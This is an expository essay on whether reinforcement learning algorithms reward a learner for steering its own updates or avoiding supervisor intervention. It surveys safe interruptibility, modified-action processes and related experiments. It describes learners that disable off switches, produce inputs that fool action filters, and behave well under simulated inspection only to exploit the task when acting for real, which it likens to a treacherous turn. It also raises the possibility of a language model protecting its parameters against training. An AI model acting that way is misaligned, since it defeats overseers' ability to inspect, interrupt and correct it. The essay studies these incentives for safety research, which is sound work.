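# Do policy-gradient and RLHF-style training give a model incentives over its own updates?

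## How a learner's behaviour can affect its own updates

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule assigns numbers to the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Engineers use these methods to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. For language models, the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the scores usually come from a model of what human raters prefer.

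In ordinary supervised learning, somebody assembles the training examples beforehand, and the model's answers do not change them. In reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour produces the data for its next update. A model could therefore, in principle, behave in ways that steer its own training, for instance by avoiding situations in which training would change it. Developers rely on further training to correct faults, and an algorithm that rewarded this kind of steering would weaken that safeguard. Whether an algorithm rewards it depends on how the algorithm assigns credit, which differs a good deal between methods.

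### The training loop

In the standard description, an agent acts in an environment. At each step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent takes an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, which is a number, and moves to a new state. A state might be the angles and velocities of a robot's arm or the pixels of a video game (Santana, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a conversation with a chatbot is an episode whose length nobody knows in advance.

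The agent's *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Its *parameters* $\theta$ are the numbers that training changes. In a small problem these can be the entries of a table with one row per state, and in a large one they are the weights of a neural network.

Rewards often arrive late, so most algorithms credit an action with its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

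$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks distant rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that comes fifteen steps later adds 0.86 to the return. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the learner myopic.

One of Santana's examples shows how the return credits an action for later rewards. An agent stands on either hard ground or sand, and can move or stay. It gets a reward of +1 per step only for staying on the sand, where the food is. Moving off the hard ground gives no reward and succeeds 80% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying on the sand forever gives a return of 10. The value $v$ of moving from the hard ground, and trying again after each failure, therefore satisfies $v = 0.9\,(0.8 \times 10 + 0.2\,v)$, which gives about 8.8. The move gets a large credit even though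 it brings no immediate reward. Reinforcement learning is meant to reward actions for their delayed consequences, so the interesting issue is how far the credit reaches.

After the agent acts, the algorithm makes an *update*, one change to the parameters computed from the recorded behaviour. Many algorithms compute it by gradient ascent, which moves the parameters a little in the direction that raises the score fastest. Santana gives the example of $f = 10 - \theta_1^2 - 3\theta_2^2$, where one step of size 0.05 from $(1, 1)$ moves the parameters to $(0.9, 0.7)$ and raises $f$ from 6 to 7.72. In reinforcement learning, nobody can write $f$ down, because it depends on how the environment responds. The algorithm has to estimate the slope from the agent's actions and the rewards it received, so the agent's behaviour affects the update.

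Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains in rounds. The current policy fills a buffer with recorded experience, the algorithm takes several gradient steps on that buffer, and the policy with the new parameters fills the next one. The *update boundary* is the moment when new parameters replace old ones. Credit crosses this boundary if an action is rewarded for what happens after the replacement.

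### What different methods learn from

*Value-based* methods learn to predict returns and derive the behaviour from the predictions. Q-learning, the classic case, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it nudges that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ is a step size. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The formula uses only one observed reward and replaces all later rewards with the algorithm's own estimate for the next state. This is called *bootstrapping*.

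*Policy gradient* methods adjust the action probabilities directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, waits for the episode to end and then changes the parameters in proportion to

$$G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta).$$

The gradient factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the recorded action more likely, and the return scales the step in that direction. Over many episodes, probability shifts toward actions with better returns. PPO is also a policy-gradient method, and it adds a learned estimate of future return, the *critic*, to reduce noise.

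*Evolution strategies* do not look at individual actions at all. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to the parameters, run a whole episode with each noisy copy, and move the parameters towards the copies that scored well:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\, \epsilon_i$$

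where $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $F_i$ its total return and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. Policy gradients put the randomness into the actions, as Salimans and colleagues explain, while evolution strategies put it into the parameters. The practical result is that a single number per episode is enough for the update. Whatever raised that number, by whatever route, counts in favour of the whole parameter vector.

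Methods also differ in whose behaviour they learn from. *On-policy* methods update a policy with data from that same policy. *Off-policy* methods can use data from elsewhere, such as older versions of the policy, other agents or human demonstrations. Each family includes both kinds. Among value-based methods, Q-learning is off-policy, but the closely related Sarsa is on-policy. Among methods that learn a policy directly, REINFORCE and PPO are on-policy, and soft actor-critic is off-policy.

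### Two ways behaviour can matter beyond its reward

The loop described so far assumes that the action the policy picks is the one that takes effect, but in practice something may intervene. Suppose a company trains a self-driving car with a safety driver at the wheel. The policy steers towards the edge of the road, and the driver grabs the wheel and keeps the car in its lane. The *intended action* was to drift, the *executed action* was to keep straight, and the recorded reward reflects the executed action. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) formalises this case. Its framework lets the probability of the executed action depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internals and lets it proceed only if satisfied. A policy can then gain or lose reward depending on how much interference it provokes,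 and learning algorithms differ in how they respond.

The other possibility is that a learner's behaviour changes the data used for its later updates. For example, a news site's recommendation program might learn to predict which articles people will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that such a program can raise its accuracy by making better predictions or by changing the users so that they are easier to predict. If the site shows inflammatory articles, it may lose its moderate readers, and the program's later updates will then be based on the clicks of those who stayed.

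In that example, behaviour influences later updates through its effect on the readers, who do not reset between updates. Behaviour can also influence later updates when every episode starts afresh, because recorded behaviour goes into an update, the update changes the policy, and the changed policy collects different data for all the updates after it. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of influence in PPO. It compares the final policy with the one that would have resulted if a single recorded sample had been missing from a single gradient step and the rest of training had been replayed from there. It splits the difference into an *optimization effect*, which passes from one parameter setting to the next through the gradient steps, and a *sampling effect*, which arises because a slightly different policy gathers slightly different data.

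A sample's long-run influence can have the opposite sign to its immediate influence. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful when judged by a single round of training but proved helpful over a longer stretch. In tests with two simulated walking robots, they also compared predicted influence with the actual result of removing data and retraining. Including the sampling effect barely changed how well the predictions matched the results. The rank correlation went from 0.191 with the optimization effect alone to 0.192 with both effects on one robot, and stayed at 0.218 on the other. These correlations are weak and cover only two rounds of training, so I don't think they show that the sampling effect stays small over a long run.

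The measurements establish that samples influence later updates, but any sample with a nonzero gradient has some influence. The researchers calculate this influence after the fact, and the standard PPO update does not take it as an input. Showing that a behaviour changes later updates does not by itself show that training encourages the behaviour because of that effect.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

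Krueger and colleagues define the terms for that step. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance, as measured by reward, accuracy or another metric. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. An incentive that is not revealed is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

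Their most familiar example of an incentive that is present but hidden comes from supervised learning. Developers grade a spam filter on a test set, a batch of emails kept apart from the training data. The incentive to overfit to the test set is present because a filter fitted to the quirks of those emails would get a better grade. It is hidden because the training algorithm has no access to the test set, so the filter can't learn from it, however large the filter is or however long it trains. If the developers train a thousand filters and keep whichever scores best on the test set, their selection step does have access to it. The incentive is then no longer hidden from the process as a whole, even though the individual filters and the grading are the same as before.

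The news site's recommender can become more accurate by driving away readers who are harder to predict, so it has an incentive to do so. A myopic algorithm can hide this incentive because it does not account for how its recommendations affect the later audience. Selecting among several recommenders by their performance after a period of training may reveal it again.

Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding the behaviour. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change its readers' tastes may still change them by accident, because it has no incentive to preserve them either. The absence of a behaviour also doesn't show that the incentive for it is hidden. The behaviour may be too hard to learn, another incentive may outweigh it, or the training run may have missed it by chance. A trained system's behaviour is therefore poor evidence about which incentives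 its training reveals, unless the task is so simple that any revealed incentive would almost certainly affect its behaviour. For large systems, one has to examine the update rule.

### The question, stated precisely

Write one round of training as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\, g(D_k),$$

where $D_k$ is the recorded data available in round $k$ and $g$ is the direction the algorithm computes from it. Any single update contains luck, since the same policy could have produced different data. The *expected update* is the average of $g(D_k)$ over the data that could have arisen. The question is then: **does the expected update favour behaviour because of its effect on later updates?** Where a further process selects or trains the learners themselves, its updates count as well.

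An update "favours" a behaviour if it raises the probability of that behaviour. A behaviour can persist without being favoured. If an action happened to end training, for example, the policy would keep taking it indefinitely, even though no update had made it more likely.

We can test whether training reinforces an action because it influences later updates by comparing two versions of the same training set-up. The action gets the same reward up to the update boundary in both, but in one it also changes the next update so that later policies get more reward. If training raises the action's probability more in that version, and the later reward causes the difference, then credit has crossed the boundary and the incentive to influence updates is revealed. If the later reward never enters the action's credit, the incentive may well be present, but this algorithm hides it. The comparison also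 helps identify behaviours that steer later updates but gain probability for an unrelated reason, such as a high return within their own episode. In that case the steering is a by-product of training. It may matter just as much in practice, but the algorithm would have reinforced the behaviour equally if it had steered nothing.

None of this depends on what the learner knows. Langlois and Everitt make this point about cases where a supervisor changes the learner's actions. The learning algorithm never observes the rule for these changes, but the rule can still affect which policy it produces, and this effect can be studied without assuming that the policy represents the rule. Krueger and colleagues ran one of their experiments on a policy with a single parameter, which is too simple to reason about anything.

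Whether a trained model reasons about its training is a separate question that mostly concerns large language models. Such a model may have read about how developers train systems like it, and might act to protect its current parameters in order to serve a goal it learned earlier, even if no update ever rewarded the protection as such. Evidence on this question comes from the model's outputs and internal workings, whereas evidence about the expected update comes from the algorithm and the environment.

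## What tabular learners do when their actions are modified

Tabular learners store one value for each state and action in a table. In these small cases, researchers can prove what training converges to, including when a supervisor changes the learner's actions. In the proofs, no credit passes from one update to another, but the outcome depends on which description of the future the update uses. The same is true of larger systems.

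### From interruptions to modified actions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. These shutdowns lower the average reward for working outside, which gives the robot an unintended incentive to stay indoors.

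Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the policy instead of an event in the environment:

$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy the agent follows while interrupted, $I(s)$ is the chance that state $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ (a probability, unrelated to the parameters $\theta$) is a cap that rises towards 1 during training. A learner is *safely interruptible* if it ends up choosing the actions that would be best with no further interruptions.

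Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa's update uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning's uses the highest estimate for any action. Their counterexample has two states and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$. In the first state, the agent can repeat a safe action that gives a reward of 0.9, or it can collect a reward of 1 and move to a second state, where an operator may force an action that gives a reward of 0. Without interruptions, collecting 1 at every step gives a return of 2, compared with 1.8 for the safe action. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving to the second state gives an expected return of at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the first state, where the operator never interrupts, while Q-learning still learns to prefer moving to the second.

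Langlois and Everitt extend this from interruptions to any rule for changing actions. Their modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) is the standard model with one addition, an action-selection function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that the executed action is $a$ when the agent is in state $s$ and has policy $\pi$. If nobody interferes, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s)$. A supervisor who forbids certain actions sets their probability to zero and scales up the rest. A worn motor, or the rounding errors from compressing a policy to fit a small chip, can be written the same way. The executed action in one state can also depend on what the policy would do in another.

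The agent chooses its action from the state alone and does not see the modification beforehand. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this explicit by redrawing the model's causal diagram. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies a partially observable version of the framework to drones and adds a probability that the supervisor hands control back.

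### Four objectives that come apart

A policy can avoid a modification that would lower its reward in two ways. It can steer towards states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial *state incentive*. The policy can also change its own action probabilities or internal structure so that the supervisor's rule doesn't apply, for example by looking harmless on inspection. They call the incentive to do this an adversarial *policy incentive*.

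Whether a learner has either incentive depends on the objective its algorithm tries to satisfy. Four common objectives pick out the same policies in an ordinary decision process but not in a MAMDP. The most direct one is **reward maximisation**:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{RM}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Evolution strategies work this way. Anything the policy does to reduce harmful modifications raises its total reward, so this objective admits both incentives.

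Q-learning is based on **Bellman optimality**, which asks for values and a policy that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

$P_A$ does not appear in these equations. Once action $a$ is executed, the reward and next state are the same as they would be without a supervisor, and the maximum is computed as if the agent will be free to take the best action afterwards. The solution is therefore the best policy for the environment without modifications, and neither incentive arises.

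The **virtual policy value** objective replaces the maximum with an average over the policy's own intended actions:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\, Q_\pi(s',a')$$

The policy must again choose the action with the highest value. Since $P_A$ is absent here too, the solution is the same as under Bellman optimality and neither incentive arises.

The **empirical policy value** objective averages over executed actions instead:

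$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')}\, Q_\pi(s',a')$$

These values are the true returns from executing $a$ now and letting the supervisor interfere from the next step on. A learner that satisfies this objective accounts for future interference, which gives it a state incentive. But it compares actions in the current step as if it could execute any of them, so it has no policy incentive.

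The empirical objective may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct an example with one decision state and $\gamma = 0.9$. Action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 pays 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The supervisor interferes only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, and then substitutes action 2. Suppose first that the policy chooses action 3 with some probability $\alpha$ below 1 and action 1 otherwise. The value $x$ of action 3 satisfies $x = 1 + 0.9\,[2(1-\alpha) + \alpha x]$, so

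$$x = \frac{2.8 - 1.8\alpha}{1 - 0.9\alpha},$$

which is always more than 2. The policy should therefore choose action 3 with certainty. But then the supervisor steps in, the value of action 3 drops to $1 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -0.8$, and the policy should choose action 1. No policy is best according to its own values.

### What the convergence theorems require

The objectives describe where learning could converge. Langlois and Everitt also prove that three tabular algorithms do converge there, provided that rewards are bounded and the step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

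Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal values of the unmodified environment if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy also tends towards always choosing the highest-valued action. Virtual Sarsa's update replaces the executed action with an extra one drawn from the policy, as Orseau and Armstrong did to make Sarsa safely interruptible. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, and converges under the same conditions as Virtual Sarsa if the empirical objective also has a solution.

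The requirement to execute every action can go unmet even if an agent keeps trying actions at random. If the supervisor always blocks one of them, the agent never learns what it leads to. This is why Orseau and Armstrong's cap $\theta_t$ approaches 1 only gradually. There is no matching theorem for evolution strategies. They aim to maximise reward, but they search locally and can get stuck on an inferior policy.

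### The Simulation-Oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment to distinguish these learners. It represents a supervisor who tests a policy in simulation before letting it act for real. The task's reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit.

Each episode starts in a state called Choice, where the agent picks Sim or Real. It lands in the other one 10% of the time, so it gets experience of both. In Sim, the action Complete pays 0 and Exploit pays 1. In Real, Complete pays 2 and Exploit pays 3. Either action ends the episode, and a third action, Abort, ends it from any state with a reward of −3. When the agent reaches Real, the supervisor runs its policy in Sim. If the simulated action is Exploit, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. For any action other than Abort, this means

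$$P_A(a \mid \pi, \text{Real}) = \big(1 - \pi(\text{Exploit} \mid \text{Sim})\big)\,\pi(a \mid \text{Real}).$$

Each learner trained for 10 million steps in each of 100 independent runs. The evolution strategy was UH-CMA-ES, a variant designed for noisy scores. All 100 of each learner's runs ended with the same policy, which chose the actions below with more than 99% probability. The final column follows from the environment's rules and is not from the paper.

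| Learner | In Choice | In Sim | In Real | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

A policy that chose Real and completed the task in both places would earn 1.8. The three tabular learners started with such a policy because of how the code broke ties, and training moved them to policies that earned less.

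The entries in Q-learning's table explain its odd result. During training, it took a random action 10% of the time. With three actions available, a policy that prefers Exploit in Sim will therefore choose something else about one time in fifteen, and the supervisor then lets the agent act freely in Real. If the agent exploits, the table records a reward of 3 for Exploit. The other fourteen times, the executed action is Abort, so the table records the −3 for Abort and the value of Exploit doesn't change. As a result, Q-learning values the choice of Real at $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$, while the policy actually earns −2.6.

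Empirical Sarsa values Real by the action the agent executes there, usually Abort, so it learns to choose Sim. It doesn't learn that completing the task in Sim would stop the interventions. In Sim, Exploit's reward is 1 higher than Complete's, and the updates to those actions' values don't include what happens in Real.

The evolution strategy compares whole policies, so it gives up a reward of 1 in Sim, which it rarely visits, to be free to exploit in Real. Langlois and Everitt liken this to a "treacherous turn", where an AI system behaves well under observation so that it can misbehave when the stakes are higher. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because these learners make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. The evolution strategy also needed orders of magnitude more data. Its deceptive policy gets all its reward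 within the episode, and the supervisor inspects the current policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether a learner would deceive to affect a later update.

A second experiment isolates the policy incentive. It has a single state and three actions that pay 1, 0 and −1, and each episode lasts one step, so the agent has no later state to steer towards. The supervisor's rule favours whichever actions the policy makes *unlikely*, with $P_A(a \mid \pi)$ proportional to $e^{-3\pi(a)}$. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the best-paying action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy gave that action a probability of only 0.02, and earned 0.55. (REINFORCE, which the paper also ran here, behaved differently from all four.)

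### Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold

Two older test environments come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In Off-Switch, the agent walks through a corridor to a goal worth 50 and loses 1 per step. If it steps on one particular square, it has a 50% chance of being stuck there until the episode ends. It can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button, but the designers do not want it to. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 on its way to gold worth 50. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 90%, so it moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want it to avoid the whisky.

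Langlois and Everitt found that no learner did what the designers wanted in both environments. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but pressed the button. A learner that takes modified actions into account will protect itself from both damage and supervision.

This experiment is less tidy than Simulation-Oversight. The paper gives two different lengths for it (10 million and 100 million steps) and two different numbers of runs (10 and 15). In Off-Switch, the tabular learners used a fixed step size, so the convergence theorems don't apply, and some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies. The researchers also shrank the Whisky-Gold grid and biased the drunken moves away from the gold to make learning easier. The results fit the theory, but I put more weight on the proofs.

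Developers can get both desired behaviours by choosing which action to record. If the training data contains the *executed* action, Q-learning treats a drunken stumble like any other action and updates as if the agent could do better next time. If the data contains the *intended* action, Q-learning treats the stumble as a property of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. In Leike and colleagues' tests on Off-Switch, Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, but this depended on a code change that made it learn from the forced action instead of the one it had proposed. Recording the intended action turns a modification into an ordinary feature of the environment only if the modification depends only on the state and the policy's action probabilities there. This method doesn't work in Simulation-Oversight, because the supervisor looks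 at a different state.

### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" do not settle it

Orseau and Armstrong attributed the contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa to Sarsa learning on-policy and Q-learning off-policy. Leike and colleagues explained their own results the same way. Rainbow drank the whisky with its usual off-policy update and avoided it with a Sarsa update. In Off-Switch, the on-policy method A2C learned to press the button.

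Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and converges to the same values as Q-learning. The explanation also fails without Virtual Sarsa, which arguably isn't on-policy because it evaluates the intended policy using data from the executed one. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy are both unambiguously on-policy, and they learned different behaviour in Simulation-Oversight. We can better predict the result from whether the update represents the future as the best available action, the action the policy intends, the action the agent executes, or the total reward of the whole policy.

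A detail of the Rainbow experiments fits this account. Rainbow normally adds up several observed rewards before relying on its own estimate of the rest. Leike and colleagues reduced this to a single reward because with three, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. They regarded the longer sum as partly on-policy, but with it the update also includes more of what happened after drinking.

### Environments that respond to the policy

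In a MAMDP, the policy affects outcomes only through the executed actions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a broader class of problems in which rewards and transitions can depend directly on the policy. In their example, other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car because they know it is cautious. A trial in which the car drove cautiously on randomly chosen days would miss this effect, because the other drivers would not know which days those were.

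Their simplest case is based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory in which someone predicts your choice and sets the prizes accordingly. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy takes action 1. On average, action 1 pays $10p$ and action 2 pays $5 + 10p$, so action 2 is better by 5 whatever the policy is. The average reward of the policy as a whole is

$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,$$

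which is highest when the agent *always* takes action 1. A learner that compares the two actions under its current policy will drift towards action 2 and earn 5, when it could have earned 10.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent has that policy. Their result covers value-based learners that tend towards always choosing the highest-valued action, and whose value estimates become accurate whenever the policy converges. If such a learner's policy converges, it must be ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. The evolution strategy's policy in Simulation-Oversight is not ratifiable, because Exploit always gives more reward than Complete in Sim, so no learner that meets these conditions could converge to it.

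The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy converges. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death chooses with the same probabilities as the traveller's policy. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that takes its highest-valued action except for occasional exploration can never settle on an even split, so it never converges. Softmax learners, which turn estimated values into smoothly varying probabilities, can settle on a mixture. In a lopsided version of the problem, they reliably found the ratifiable policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also give a three-action problem in which softmax learners almost surely fail to converge.

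*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these failures as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, instead of only learning action values. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to later work, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

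## Monte Carlo policy gradients when executed actions are modified

The convergence theorems for tabular learners cover algorithms that estimate the value of each action and then prefer the best one. REINFORCE is instead a *Monte Carlo* method, which means it relies only on observed returns and does not estimate action values. Its average update is the gradient of expected return if nobody interferes with the actions. If a supervisor does interfere, the average update can differ from that gradient, depending largely on which action the developers put in the training data.

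### What the update leaves out

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$. To keep the formulas short, assume that every episode ends and that $\gamma = 1$. An episode $\tau$ is a sequence of states, actions and rewards with total return $G(\tau)$, and it occurs with probability $p_\theta(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau G(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\,\big].$$

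In an ordinary decision process, the probability of an episode is a product:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \mu(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P_S(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\mu$ gives the starting state and $P_S$ the transitions. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$. The environment's terms have a gradient of zero, so the algorithm can run without them. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) stresses that these methods also work without a formula for the reward, as long as samples of it are available.

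What remains is the whole episode's return multiplied by the sum of the factors $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$. Statisticians call each of these factors a *score*. The average score in any state is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Rewards earned before an action therefore contribute nothing to its average update, so REINFORCE can replace $G(\tau)$ with $G_t$, the return from that action onwards.

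In a MAMDP, the executed action has probability $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ instead of $\pi(a \mid s)$. The same steps then give

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log P_A(a_t \mid \pi_\theta, s_t)\Big].$$

Computing this requires information about how the supervisor's rule changes with the parameters. REINFORCE multiplies the return by $\nabla \log \pi$, so it leaves out at least part of that effect. How much it leaves out depends on whether the data contains the intended or the executed action.

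### Recording the intended action

Suppose the policy samples an intended action $i_t$, and the supervisor's rule then produces the executed action $a_t$ with probability $K(a_t \mid i_t, s_t, \pi_\theta)$. The probability of the pair is $\pi(i_t \mid s_t)$ times $K$, so the gradient splits into two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(i_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t G_t\, \nabla \log K(a_t \mid i_t, s_t, \pi_\theta)\Big]$$

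If the developers record intended actions, REINFORCE's average update equals the first part exactly and leaves out the second. It is the gradient of return *with the modification rule held fixed* as it is for the current policy.

A worn motor turns a given command into the same movement regardless of the rest of the policy, so its $K$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, the second part is zero, and REINFORCE follows the full gradient. The policy can then learn to avoid modifications in the current step as well as in later ones. If a filter replaces certain proposals with something costly, the poor return makes the policy less likely to propose those actions and more likely to propose ones that pass. This is part of what Langlois and Everitt mean by an adversarial policy incentive. They cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent trained behind a learned action filter came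 to produce adversarial examples, inputs that the filter misjudged.

The second part of the gradient matters when the supervisor looks at more than the sampled action, such as how the policy would behave in another state or the network's internals. Changing either of these changes $K$, but that effect isn't credited to any recorded action.

Recording intentions has a drawback even when the gradient has no missing terms. When a safety driver corrects a self-driving car's every drift, the car goes straight and earns the same reward whether the policy intends to drift or not. The gradient is correctly zero, because the policy's choice doesn't affect the return while the driver is there. But this means training doesn't discourage drifting, and the car will drift off the road once the driver is gone. Langlois and Everitt give this as a reason for wanting a learner that ignores interventions that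 will be absent in deployment.

### Recording the executed action

Recording the action the car took works well for Q-learning, but not for the score in REINFORCE. Q-learning estimates an action's value from what follows it, so it doesn't matter who chose the action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends training the critic on the executed action, and not only on the unsafe proposal, when using a *shield*, a module that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they reach the environment. The score in REINFORCE measures how the parameters affect the chance that the policy picks an action, and the executed action may have come from something other than the policy.

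The size of the error is easy to calculate for a policy that stores one number $\nu_a$ per action and chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\nu_a}$. Let $q_a$ be the average return after executing action $a$. The average REINFORCE update to $\nu_j$ in a given state is

$$u_j = P_A(j)\,q_j - \pi(j)\,\bar{q}, \qquad \bar{q} = \sum_a P_A(a)\,q_a.$$

For the car, $P_A(\text{straight}) = 1$ because the driver always corrects it. If each corrected step gets a reward of +1, the update to the entry for going straight is $1 - \pi(\text{straight})$, which is positive, so the policy gradually copies the driver. If the developers instead use a reward of −1 per step to make the car arrive sooner, the update becomes $-(1 - \pi(\text{straight}))$, and training pushes the policy towards drifting, although no recorded step contains a drift.

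In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward changes individual updates but not their average. Grosse and Ba illustrate this in *Lecture 20* with a classifier that gets one more point for a correct answer than for a wrong one. With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong answer has no effect. With 10 and 11, REINFORCE makes both wrong and correct answers more likely, with a slightly larger increase for correct ones. With −10 and −9, it makes both less likely. Grosse and Ba solve this by subtracting a baseline, which they say leaves the gradient unbiased.

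That guarantee depends on the average score being zero. If the recorded actions come from $P_A$, the average score for entry $j$ is

$$\sum_a P_A(a)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=j] - \pi(j)\big) = P_A(j) - \pi(j),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=j]$ is 1 if $a = j$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the return therefore adds $-b\,(P_A(j) - \pi(j))$ to the average update. A negative baseline raises the probability of whatever the supervisor executes more often than the policy would, and a positive baseline lowers it. In the car example, the constant −1 per step did the same thing in reverse. If the baseline is the average return, the car's update is zero, so the policy doesn't learn to go straight at all.

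Rewards from earlier in the episode also stop averaging out. In standard REINFORCE, crediting an action with the whole episode's return gives the same average update as crediting it only with the return from that action onwards. When the data records the modified actions instead of the ones the policy sampled, the two versions have different average updates, because the earlier rewards multiply a score whose average isn't zero.

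### Correcting the score

If the developers know the modification rule, they can include its probabilities when computing the gradient. This is easiest when a supervisor only forbids certain actions (an *action mask*), because $P_A$ then has a simple formula. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes an implementation by Huang and Ontañón that computes the gradient from these masked probabilities. The average score under the masked policy is zero again, so a baseline doesn't bias the gradient.

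The correction also changes what the policy learns about forbidden actions. In a tabular policy, the entry for a masked action has no effect on the masked probabilities, so its gradient is zero and training leaves it unchanged. If the developers later remove the mask, the action's probability will depend on how that untrained entry compares with the others. Training with the correction follows the true gradient of the masked task, but it doesn't teach the policy to avoid the forbidden action without the mask.

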